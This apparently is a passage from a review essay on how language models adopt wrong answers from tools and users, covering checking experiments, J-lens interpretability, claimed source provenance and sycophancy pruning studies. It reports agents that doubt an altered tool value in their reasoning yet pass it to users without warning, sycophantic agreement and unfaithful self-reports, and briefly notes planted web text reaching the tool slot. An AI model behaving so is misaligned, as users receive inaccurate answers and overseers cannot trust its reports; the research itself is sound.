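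In the other hard tasks, the model must find the currents in a resistor network or locate a gene-like stretch of DNA called an *open reading frame*. Across the eighteen model-task combinations considered informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in thirteen of them.

Their threshold for "informative" is low, however. A checker qualifies if it accepts at least 30% of right answers and rejects at least 30% of wrong ones, which a coin would also do. Both ends of the range come from reading frames, where the checkers are no better than a coin:

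- Llama-3.1-70B, which adopts 99% of what it rejected, accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.
- Ministral-8B, which adopts 42%, accepts 68% of both.

The heat problems are much better evidence, because several models check them almost perfectly.

| Model | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Adopts wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 91% | 100% | 98% |
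| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Ministral-8B | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| Ministral-14B | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 60% |

These checkers accept nearly all the right answers, so they aren't just rejecting everything. There is a real gap here between checking an answer and using it, although the checker could still write out its working. The gap also varies a lot between models. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-14B check about equally well, but their adoption rates differ by almost 40 percentage points.

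The study also found that in 34 of 42 combinations, the adoption rate for rejected candidates is within one percentage point of the rate for all wrong candidates. This is weaker evidence than it seems that rejection makes no difference. When a model rejects 99% of wrong candidates, the two groups are almost the same, so their rates can't differ by more than one point whether or not rejection affects adoption.

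The comparison works better when the checker is right only some of the time. One such task is to give the reverse complement of a DNA sequence, which the model can check letter by letter. On this task, rejecting an answer does make several models less likely to adopt it. Gemma-4-31B adopts 11% of the wrong sequences it rejected, Llama-3.1-70B adopts 50%, and Qwen3-8B adopts 99%.

A genetics task gives the clearest case of a model that checks answers well and usually doesn't adopt wrong ones. The model must assign genes to family members in a way that fits their visible traits and the rules of inheritance. Gemma-4-31B judges every proposal correctly and adopts 18% of the wrong ones. It solves only 16% of these problems unaided, so it can't usually be replacing the wrong proposal with a correct answer of its own. The odds of adoption are about 19 times higher for a wrong proposal that fits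 the traits than for one that doesn't, though some of that difference may come from prior support. Qwen3-32B also checks these proposals fairly well, with a balanced score of 0.86, but it adopts 66% of the wrong ones it rejected.

### When the model has room to work

Lifting the ban on working should reduce adoption if the ban fully explains it. On the physics and DNA problems, Kawada and Kellis also let models write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve used a median of 33 tokens or fewer, hardly more than the answer itself. Most models therefore don't start checking an answer just because the prompt allows it.

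Gemma-4-31B adopts fewer wrong answers when it has space to work through the problem. On the resistor problems, it adopts 93% of wrong answers when it has to reply at once. With working allowed, it adopts 45% in the third of trials with the least working, 40% in the middle third and 21% in the third with the most. The thirds aren't a controlled comparison, because the model determines how much it writes. The drop from 93% is more convincing, because the researchers changed the prompt to allow working.

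However, the drop may come from solving the problem again rather than from checking the proposal. Gemma-4-31B solves 82% of these networks, while the other models solve at most 14%. In 317 trials it replaced the wrong proposal with the right answer, and in 196 it still adopted the proposal. In 54 of those 196, its own working contained every correct value. The model could read that working when it answered, so a lack of time to find the values doesn't explain why it adopted the proposal in those 54 trials.

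Extra work doesn't always lead to an answer. On systems of linear equations, Llama-3.1-70B reached its token limit without an answer in about 13% of its trials. In most of those replies, the model repeatedly computes a result, checks it against the reported value and tries again. The conflict clearly affected the model's behaviour, but a table of adoption rates wouldn't show this.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied models that can call a tool again. They tested fourteen models with a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They altered the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For code, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

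| Tool | Agents adopt the altered content | Same, on tasks they get right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% |
| Summaries from another model | 40% | 27% |
| Code | 36% | 34% |

The last column counts a task as right if the model solves it in at least two of three attempts. Some of this deference is reasonable for web searches, because facts change and a search result may be newer than the model's training data. But the rate stays above one half even for questions whose answers never change. Without search results, all fourteen models name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II when given altered search results.

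Arithmetic doesn't go out of date, so the code results are easier to interpret. The four GPT models solve 85 to 94% of the calculations without a tool, but adopt the altered output on 49 to 60% of those they can solve.

Yang and colleagues found that some agents questioned a returned value in their written reasoning, and even stated the right one, before passing the wrong one to the user. The agents rarely warned the user of the conflict. They also often made more tool calls after an altered output than after a correct one, especially with code.

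These cases resemble the 54 in which Gemma-4-31B had written out the right currents. A written doubt doesn't prove that the model held a firm verdict and ignored it, because what a model writes about its answer can differ from what determines the answer. When researchers alter Llama-3.1-8B's answer, for example, the verdict it states afterwards follows the altered answer. But the doubts do rule out the simplest objection to the 3-SAT result, that the models had no chance to check.

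Yang and colleagues also found that the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering adopts 19% of altered code outputs, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. Instructing agents to verify tool outputs reduced adoption of altered outputs for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the outputs were correct. How much a model uses its own checks therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a recruitment gain measured when the model is told to give only the answer may not hold under other instructions.

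### The check inside the network

Kawada and Kellis tested recruitment more directly for the last digit, by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changed. They looked for a direction in the model's vectors that separates digit-keeping candidates, such as 137, from digit-breaking ones, such as 138. On new problems, a linear probe scored 0.840 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.752 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 when they shuffled the labels, so Llama encodes the distinction at least as clearly as Gemma.

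They then steered both models along this direction. In Gemma, this moved the margin 4.31 times as far as steering by the same amount in a random direction, and 7.51 times as far on a second set of problems. In Llama, it moved the margin slightly less than random steering did, 0.84 times as far on the first set and 0.83 times on the second.

The models' written answers showed the same difference. When the researchers applied the push throughout the reply, Gemma's adoption rate rose from 37% at one end of the steering range to 53% at the other, while Llama's hardly changed. Pushing in the random direction changed Gemma's rate by 1.5 percentage points.

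The choice of layer doesn't explain Llama's result. In a sweep of the layers, the largest change in the margin at any Llama layer was 0.186 nats, compared with 4.102 in Gemma. Eighteen of Gemma's layers, all in the upper two fifths of the network, moved the margin by at least 1 nat and by at least three times as much as the random control.

According to the study's abstract, representations of verification have "little-to-no causal impact on answers". This is true of Llama-3.1-8B but not of Gemma-4-E4B. The results for other models lie in between, as the next table shows. The table's middle column gives the behavioural effect, in log-odds, of keeping the last digit when prior support is equal. The last column gives the change in the margin when steering moves the vector by about the natural distance between digit-keeping and digit-breaking candidates.

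| Model | Effect of keeping the last digit | Effect of steering, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.045 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.94 | +0.199 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +1.41 | not interpretable |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.24 | +0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.69 | +0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.60 | +0.030 |

Gemma-4-31B has no usable figure because even small random pushes changed its margin by several nats in either direction. In Llama the effect is tiny and has the wrong sign, but its interval excludes zero, so the direction may not represent a check in the way its label suggests.

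At its natural strength, the direction in Gemma-4-E4B changes the odds by only about 22%, or 0.2 nats. Larger changes required pushes of up to three times the vector's length. By comparison, a report adds 7 to 36 nats to its candidate in arithmetic. The last-digit check has a real effect in Gemma, but along this direction it is far too weak to stop most reports.

The behavioural and internal results agree for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the comparison that Kawada and Kellis emphasise. They agree less well for the other models. For Qwen3-8B, the effect is negative in behaviour but positive under steering. Five usable models are also too few to establish a general relation.

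The null result for Llama also covers only one direction at a time, and Llama could combine several representations to check an answer. It could also use a different representation from the one the probe finds. A digit-breaking candidate is often the digit-keeping one plus 1, so a probe might separate them by features of the digits without any comparison to the right answer. These experiments also cover only last digits in sums. No one has steered a model along a direction for broken clauses or wrong heats, so the internal experiments can't explain the 3-SAT results.

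Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, found a similar gap between reading a model's state and changing its behaviour. They studied a different decision, in which the model chooses whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline, before any tool has returned a value. A probe detected when the model was about to make a particular kind of mistake, and steering then pushed it towards the right choice. The probe worked about equally well across the middle layers, but steering was much less effective at some of them than at others.

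Steering also did more damage than the overall score showed. In Phi-3.5-mini, it produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it broke 52 of the 93 already correct decisions on which the probe fired. Li and Li therefore track where each changed decision ends up, not just how many change. The choice of direction also mattered, since in three other models none of 59 random directions did as well as the chosen one.

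The same caution applies to Gemma-4-E4B. Steering along the last-digit direction made it adopt more of the proposed answers, but applying the same steering to every proposal favours adoption whether or not the proposal is right. The result shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that a stronger response would help the model distinguish 137 from 127.

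## Whether the model can report the state that decides its answer

In the last-digit experiments, Kawada and Kellis tested whether a check affected the answer. They also tested whether a model can put into words the internal state that determines whether it adopts a value. They conclude that Llama-3.1-8B cannot report any part of that state. This conclusion depends on the J-lens, the readout used to find *Texas* and *Canberra* inside Gemma, and on a claim about what the J-lens captures.

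### How the J-lens gives each word a direction

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, devised the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it is about to do so. Suppose a researcher nudges the vector at layer ℓ and records how the final-layer vectors respond, at the same position and at all later ones. For small nudges the response is roughly proportional, and a matrix of slopes, the *Jacobian*, describes it. The slopes for a single prompt partly reflect what that prompt happens to do with the information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions t and t′, where t′ is never earlier than t:

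J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The unembedding matrix has one row, u, for each token in the vocabulary. The token's direction at layer ℓ is

v = J_ℓᵀ u

Pushing the layer's vector along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "rugby" at some point. The lens scores every token by how strongly the current vector points along that token's direction. The logit lens in effect treats J_ℓ as the identity matrix, so the two lenses agree in the last layers and diverge in earlier ones.

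To split a vector into two parts, Gurnee and colleagues find its best approximation using only a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. This approximation is the vector's *J-space* part, and the rest is the remainder. The limit matters because Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so an unlimited number of J-lens directions could probably reproduce any vector. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the vectors.

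### Why its inventors call it a workspace

According to global workspace theory, a small amount of information in the human brain becomes available to many specialised processes at any moment, and this is the information people can report. Gurnee and colleagues look for something similar in language models. They call a set of representations a workspace if the model can report them, bring them up on instruction, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, while routine processing runs without them. They built the J-space to satisfy the first condition, reportability, and then tested the others.

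In one test, the model thinks of a sport and names it. The researchers replaced the chosen concept with another, using either the J-space part of the concept's vector or the remainder, and scaled all the edits to the same size. The new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder. Part of this difference follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

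The reasoning tests are less circular. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. It answers 6 when researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in its internal representation, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the hidden step's representation produced the new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation produced it 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

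Another experiment shows that one edit can change a model's report without changing other behaviour. The researchers give Claude a Spanish passage and swap the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it reads the question. Claude then says the passage is in French, and names Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish.

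Outside reviewers mostly accept that the J-lens finds something important. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, see many close parallels. In the same collection, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a shared working memory overwhelming and reports replicating the core results in Qwen3.6-27B. Butlin and colleagues agree that some representations are privileged but consider it an open question whether they form a single workspace. The experiment on reported numbers depends only on the narrower claim that the J-space part of a vector contains what the model can report.

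### Swapping one part at a time

Kawada and Kellis took 60 arithmetic items and paired two runs for each, one that adopts the reported value and one that does not. At one position, in layers 19 to 30 of Llama's 32, they moved material from the second run into the first. Write P(h) for the J-space part of a vector h, built from up to 25 directions. The three main swaps replace h_adopt with

whole vector: h_reject

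J-space part only: h_adopt − P(h_adopt) + P(h_reject)

remainder only: h_reject − P(h_reject) + P(h_adopt)

They repeated the experiment in Qwen3-8B with a J-lens fitted to that model. The table shows the share of items on which each model gave the reported value, with the number of items in brackets.

| What the researchers swapped | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.467 (28) | 0.417 (25) |
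| Whole vector | 0.000 (0) | 0.217 (13) |
| J-space part | 0.467 (28) | 0.417 (25) |
| Remainder | 0.000 (0) | 0.250 (15) |
| Random 25-dimensional part | 0.467 (28) | 0.417 (25) |

In Llama, swapping only the remainder has the same effect as swapping the whole vector, and correct answers rise from 3 to 28. Swapping only the J-space part does not change the counts. In Qwen, swapping the whole vector removes twelve adoptions, and the remainder accounts for ten of them. This drop of twelve is small and only just meets the study's minimum for an informative result.

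Without any swap, Llama adopts the value on only 28 of the 60 items, so the description of the first run as adopting the value is not true of every item. Only those 28 items, and 25 in Qwen, can show a drop.

The effect of the remainder in Llama is not just damage. When Kawada and Kellis replaced the remainder's change with an equally large change in a random direction, Llama still adopted 21 values, compared with none after the real swap. The result also holds when the J-space part may use anywhere from 5 to 200 directions. Swapping it then leaves 27 or 28 adoptions, and swapping the remainder always leaves none. (The repeat with 25 directions gives 27, so the invariance is very slightly less than exact.)

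One arm hints at an effect of the J-space part. When the random change replaced the remainder's change, adding the real J-space change lowered adoption further, from 21 items to 17, though a difference of four items could easily be noise.

### Whether the J-space swap could have worked

A swap that changes nothing is informative only if a similar swap would change something when the relevant information is present. The random control can't establish this, because it also changes nothing. It was very unlikely to have an effect, since 25 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.6% of the squared length of the difference between two vectors.

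The Spanish passage is an example of a suitable control. The edit changed the model's report but not its continuation, so it evidently reached something the model uses. In Llama, the J-space swap changed neither the answer nor the model's stated verdict on the reported value. If the J-space part contains what Llama can report, some report should depend on it, but the Llama experiment doesn't identify one.

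Evidence from other models helps only a little, because each model needs its own lens. The Texas-for-California swap in Gemma-3-4B-it shows that these edits can work in small models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that erasing the J-lens direction of a false answer in Minerva-7B produced 11 corrections on 25 prompts, while erasing control directions produced none. But the automatic grader sometimes counted answers as corrected when they were already right or had become worse. The paper concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening.

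In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who did what to whom, as in a sentence about a doctor treating a nurse. To check that their edits were strong enough, they swapped the lens components for the two people. This control failed in all three of their models, changing the probability of the other person's name by less than half a percentage point when they had required at least five. They therefore accept that their edits may have been too weak to affect the roles.

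They also found that removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's position in Gemma-3-27B-IT cut accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a comparison task held up, and removing a random part of the same size caused almost no damage specific to roles. The same kind of removal had no specific effect in the other two models. A comparable result in Llama, on any task, would make the null result for adoption much more convincing.

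An intervention can also be too weak to show an effect. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that removing a single lens direction had no effect in one of their tests but removing ten did. The Llama tests covered a range of 5 to 200 directions, which partly addresses this concern. In the sports test, Gurnee and colleagues also enlarged the J-space part's change to match the remainder's, but none of the Llama swaps did this. Keeping the change at its natural size is the right choice for finding which part carries the difference between two particular runs, but an enlarged swap would show whether Llama's later layers respond to the J-space part at all.

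Numbers are a difficult case for the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across several tasks, the number words were the least active in the J-space and responded poorly to swaps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or that its internal representation of a number may not line up with the direction for the number's token. Either explanation could also account for the null result in Llama, but only the first supports Kawada and Kellis.

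The lens does work on some numbers. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers. In another test, swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed Claude's count of the characters in a line from 46 to 65.

This suggests a simple control for Llama, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for three-digit numbers. A researcher could prompt Llama to repeat the calculator's output, then swap the lens directions for 137 and 117 while it answers. If Llama then produced 117, the lens would be capturing numbers in a form that Llama uses to report them. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so its lens has no direction for 137, which makes the replication a weaker test than it appears.

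### What the remainder may contain

Kawada and Kellis also split Llama's vectors with a sparse autoencoder, the type of network Zhang and colleagues used to find features that make a model rely on a passage. They rebuilt each layer's vector from its 25 largest features, then swapped either this reconstruction or the remainder. Adoption fell from 0.467 to 0.117 when they swapped the reconstruction, and to 0.067 when they swapped the remainder.

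Each part alone therefore removes most of the adoptions. The two drops, 0.35 and 0.40, add up to far more than the maximum possible drop of 0.467, so they must overlap, and apparently either change is enough to stop Llama from adopting the value on most items. The result also shows that a swap built from 25 directions per layer can change these answers, although the 25 largest features may cover much more of the vector than the J-space part does.

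Kawada and Kellis acknowledge that the clean separation is specific to the J-lens. This limits their conclusion more than their abstract suggests, because the remainder is unreportable only if the J-lens captures everything the model can report. It probably doesn't, since the basic lens has directions only for single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that if the lens shows "photo", a reader can't tell whether the concept is photoperiodism or something else. Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a possible true workspace, which might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted upon. Such content would be part of the remainder even if the model could easily describe it.

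Nanda gives a reason why a reported number might be missing from the J-space. A concept that many parts of the network use is likely to have a common direction, but information that passes from one specific component to another doesn't need one. The model could copy 137 from the prompt into the answer through a narrow route of this kind. The workspace account also predicts that some copying bypasses the J-space. In line with this, Claude could still answer questions by extracting text from a passage after Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active lens directions.

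It is also unclear which position was swapped. Kawada and Kellis call it the decision-relevant position, and swapping the whole vector there at layer 19 alone removes every adoption. This would be surprising at the answer position, where overwriting the vector at layer 23 reduced the margin by only 11% of the possible amount. It would be much less surprising at the position of the reported number, which still has most of the influence at that depth.

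If the swap takes place at the number's position, replacing the whole vector is nearly the same as replacing 137 in the prompt with the other run's number. The remainder might then hold the identity of the reported number rather than a decision about whether to use it. Llama can presumably repeat a number it has just read, so it could report this information even though it lies outside the J-space. The two sets of runs differ in other ways, so this is only one possible reading. Repeating the swap separately at the number's position and at the answer position would test this reading.

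### Verdicts before and after the answer

Kawada and Kellis also asked Llama directly whether the reported value was correct, once before it answered and once after. Every reported value was wrong.

| What the researchers swapped | Adopts the value | Calls it correct before answering | Calls it correct after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Whole vector | 0 | 58 | 0 |
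| J-space part | 28 | 58 | 29 |
| Remainder | 0 | 58 | 0 |

Before answering, Llama-3.1-8B labels almost every value "correct", including at least 30 that it then doesn't adopt. Its early verdict therefore predicts its answer poorly, and this result doesn't depend on the J-lens. But the model was barely better than chance at judging sums, and a model that labels nearly everything "correct" may have no informative verdict to report. The test would be more useful in a model that judges sums well, such as Llama-3.3-70B.

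Swapping the whole vector doesn't change the early verdict either. The experiment therefore finds a state that affects the answer, but not the state behind the verdict. The J-space readout includes words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which suggest that the value is wrong. Kawada and Kellis take these words as evidence that the readout describes the verdict, but Llama's stated verdict on 58 of the 60 items is that the value is right.

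Once a model has answered, its verdict on the reported value follows that answer almost exactly. When a swap makes Llama give a different number, Llama then calls the reported value incorrect. Kawada and Kellis compare this to unfaithful explanations, in which a model's account of its reasoning differs from what produced the answer. Dehaene and Naccache compare it to people, who sometimes defend a choice they didn't make. They also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with its internal computation.

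Llama's second verdict can be explained more simply, because its answer is already in the text by then. If it has written 127, it can call 137 incorrect by comparing the two numbers, without any access to the state that produced its answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the written answer while leaving the internal state alone. If the verdict changed to match the new answer, it would be a judgment about the text.

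Neither question asks Llama to predict its own answer. A model could be wrong about whether 137 is correct but right about whether it will answer 137. A more direct test would ask the model to predict its answer before giving it, then repeat the remainder swap to see whether the prediction changes along with the answer. Dehaene and Naccache propose related tests of whether the J-space encodes a model's confidence and its detection of its own errors. So far, Gurnee and colleagues have found one suggestive sign of this in Claude. The word "damn" appears in the J-space after the model fails to suppress a thought it was told to avoid.

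## What changes when the same claim comes from a different source

A model can be given the number 137 as a tool's output, as a user's account of what a calculator showed, or as something a user believes. Kawada and Kellis varied the stated source while keeping the sum and the number the same. The stated source matters a great deal in arithmetic, but in some other tasks it matters less or has the opposite effect.

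### Tools and users in arithmetic

All nine arithmetic models adopt a wrong value more often when a tool returns it than when a user supplies it. The odds of adoption are about 3.4 times as high with the tool in Qwen3-4B, the least affected model, and about 107 times as high in Llama-3.1-70B, the most affected.

The source of a claim changes both the evidence tilt and the prior weight. When the claim comes from a tool, the tilt towards the tool's value is larger. The prior weight is also lower, so the model keeps less of the preference it had already formed.

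| Model | Prior weight, user | Prior weight, tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

If 138 starts 10 nats behind 127 in Llama-3.1-8B, the discount alone cuts the deficit to 5.1 nats when a user reports 138 and to 1.1 nats when a tool does. The tool's report therefore needs 4 nats less tilt to put 138 ahead. But the discount also shrinks the lead of a reported value that the model already favours. A 5-nat lead falls to about 2.6 nats with a user and about 0.6 nats with a tool, and only the tool's larger tilt can make up the difference.

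The tool's advantage should therefore be greatest for candidates with little prior support. Kawada and Kellis measured this in eight models. In six of them, the advantage was clearly greater for such candidates, by 3.5 to 17.1 percentage points, and no model showed the reverse. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since models already adopt well-supported candidates so often that a tool has little room to raise the rate.

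The lower weight for tools also counts against the idea that models discount their earlier preferences to allow for mistakes they share with users. A calculator is less likely to make those mistakes, so under this explanation the weight should be closer to 1 when a tool supplies the number, but it is further away.

Size doesn't determine how a model treats tool outputs. Llama-3.3-70B is the same size as Llama-3.1-70B but is more selective about them. Its preference for the correct last digit differs between multiplication and exact division, and this difference is about four times as large as in Llama-3.1-70B.

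### "My calculator showed" and "I believe"

Models respond in much the same way to a calculator, a Python program and a maths evaluator. The user's wording matters more than which tool is named. When the user writes "I believe the answer is 137" instead of "my calculator showed 137", adoption falls in all nine models, by a median of 17.6 percentage points. When the user reports a calculator result with a note of doubt, adoption is between these two levels in eight of the nine.

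The same user therefore has more influence when they describe a computation, which is hard to explain as deference to the user as a person. The wording probably acts mainly through the tilt. Within each channel, the prior weights for the different wordings agree to within 0.1, so mentioning a calculator doesn't lower Llama-3.1-8B's prior weight from the user level to the tool level.

### Why text cannot establish where it came from

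Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance, or origin. A message that begins "my calculator showed" has *claimed provenance* because its own words name a source, though the model cannot confirm that the calculator exists. A message in the slot reserved for tool outputs has *role-based provenance*, which comes from its place in the conversation. *Authenticated provenance* requires confirmation from something outside the text.

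Their argument starts from the fact that the model sees only the transcript. If a calculator and a person can both produce the same transcript, the model has to respond to the two cases in the same way, because nothing it reads differs between them. Any extra weight that it gives to calculators then goes to the person as well. In Bayesian terms, reading a transcript T multiplies the odds that a message came from a tool by

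P(T | tool) / P(T | user)

and a person who imitates the tool's messages perfectly brings this ratio to 1.

One remedy is a message authentication code. The tool computes a short tag from its output and a secret key, and software outside the model checks the tag before passing the message on. Someone without the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid tag. A line in the prompt that reads "signature verified" would not work, because anyone who can write in the prompt can add that line.

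This argument assumes the worst case, in which someone is imitating a tool. Otherwise, "my calculator showed 137" is decent evidence that a calculator was involved, and it is reasonable to give it more weight than a bare opinion. An imitator's gain also depends on where they can write. A user who can write only in the user's turn can exploit the calculator wording, but needs access to the tool slot to get the tool's full advantage. Text planted on a web page could reach that slot if a search tool returned the page. Authentication would not make the content correct either, since a genuine calculator can return 137 because somebody mistyped the sum.

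### Where the tool advantage reverses

On word problems, models still adopt a claim more often when it is attributed to a tool. But when Kawada and Kellis fit word problems, linear systems and logic formulas together, attributing a claim to a tool makes Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B less likely to adopt it, presumably because of the linear systems or the logic formulas. Llama-3.3-70B also follows tools less than it follows users when asked for the reverse complement of a DNA sequence.

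Across all combinations of model and task, the average advantage is still positive, at about six nats of log-odds. Only about a fifth of the variation around that average comes from differences between models that hold across tasks, while roughly half or more comes from particular pairings of model and task. These estimates are rough for logic formulas, where most models adopt nearly every proposal from any source. Even so, a model's arithmetic results are a poor guide to how it will treat a tool on other tasks.

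### Experts, textbooks and stated accuracy

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared a wider range of sources. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. They kept questions that a model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it. To make the wrong option plausible, they used the one that Llama-3.3-70B rated highest.

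The models followed experts, reference works and groups of agreeing sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a friend or a stranger with no credentials. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often, in many cases by a large margin.

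Adoption also rose with the source's stated accuracy, which was 20%, 50% or 90%. For a question with k options, a source with accuracy r whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options should multiply the odds of the answer it names, against any other, by

r(k − 1) / (1 − r)

With ten options, this gives 2.25, 9 and 81. Even the source that is right 20% of the time deserves some weight, because a guess would be right only 10% of the time. A sensible reader would therefore also show a rise, but this doesn't establish that the models moved by the right amount, which also depends on how confident they were before the claim.

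An answer returned by a lookup tool was among the most influential claims. Most of the models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the answer. This is consistent with the results for the calculator wording in arithmetic, but it suggests a smaller effect of the tool slot itself than the arithmetic results do. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Shapira and colleagues measured adoption, not prior weights.

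### Whether the model is trying to please the user

*Factual sycophancy* is agreement with a user's false belief that the model would otherwise reject. Many researchers attribute it to training on human ratings, which reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is better understood as part of *in-context updating*, the generally useful tendency to revise an answer in response to new information.

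If a model agrees to win the user's approval, it should agree less when the user can't see the answer. One version of the prompt stated that the user would see the answer and might respond, and the other stated that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both versions.

The models might have ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers added a second decision to the same prompt. "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points in either case, so the better choice depended on the audience. The researchers also asked the models directly who would receive the response.

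This is good evidence that the model's agreement does not depend on who is watching. It is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because training on approval could produce a general tendency to agree, whether or not a user is present. In both conditions, the model was also told that only factual correctness counted towards its score, which may have reduced any difference between them.

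### Resistance to users and to better sources

A model that resists users may also resist sources it should rely on. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues filled half of the set with questions that the models had got wrong, each paired with a claim endorsing the right answer.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

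Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure. But even if every answer it changed for a credible source had been a correction, it would have accepted the right answer on only 54% of the questions it had got wrong. Sonnet 5 is easier to sway and distinguishes more between sources. Describing the source as credible multiplies the odds that Sonnet 5 adopts the claim by about 14, compared with about 1.4 for Opus 5.

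Opus 5 may just hold its initial answers more firmly, whoever contradicts them. The researchers therefore also changed one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and, in two open-weight models, activation steering. The changed models adopted fewer of the user's answers, but also fewer of the credible source's. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, so the drop for the credible source was a side effect.

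### Removing a thousand weights

These correlations could arise without any shared machinery inside the network. To test for shared machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from the open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure was the same for each model:

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. None contained an expert, a textbook or a tool.
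2. For every weight w in the attention and MLP matrices, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of the sycophantic answer. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of that answer. If w is 0.02 and the slope is −0.5, removing the weight should raise ℓ by 0.01 nats.
3. They made the same estimate on 512 neutral questions and ordinary instructions, ignoring its sign, and protected the weights with the largest effects.
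4. They ranked the remaining weights within each matrix, took the 1,000 with the highest ranks across the model, and set them all to zero.

Removing a thousand weights, about one in ten million of those eligible, reduced how often Llama gave in to users from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the original wordings. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the rate at 57.4%. Neither model's score fell by more than four points on tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning new labels from examples.

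The researchers then tested claims from reliable sources, which they had not used in the selection. The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it contained, before and after pruning.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

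In Llama, pruning removed 35% of the movement towards a user's wrong answer and 53% of the movement towards a reliable source's right answer, so it reduced the useful behaviour proportionally more. In Qwen, the figures were 42% and 25%, respectively. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on agreement with users' moral views, which suggests that these weights contribute more to adopting proposed answers than to a general tendency to please users.

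As a second test, the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources.

| Compared with the weights selected for sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 85% | 70% |
| Claims from reliable sources | 39% | 30% |
| Factual recall, with no claims | 1% | 1% |

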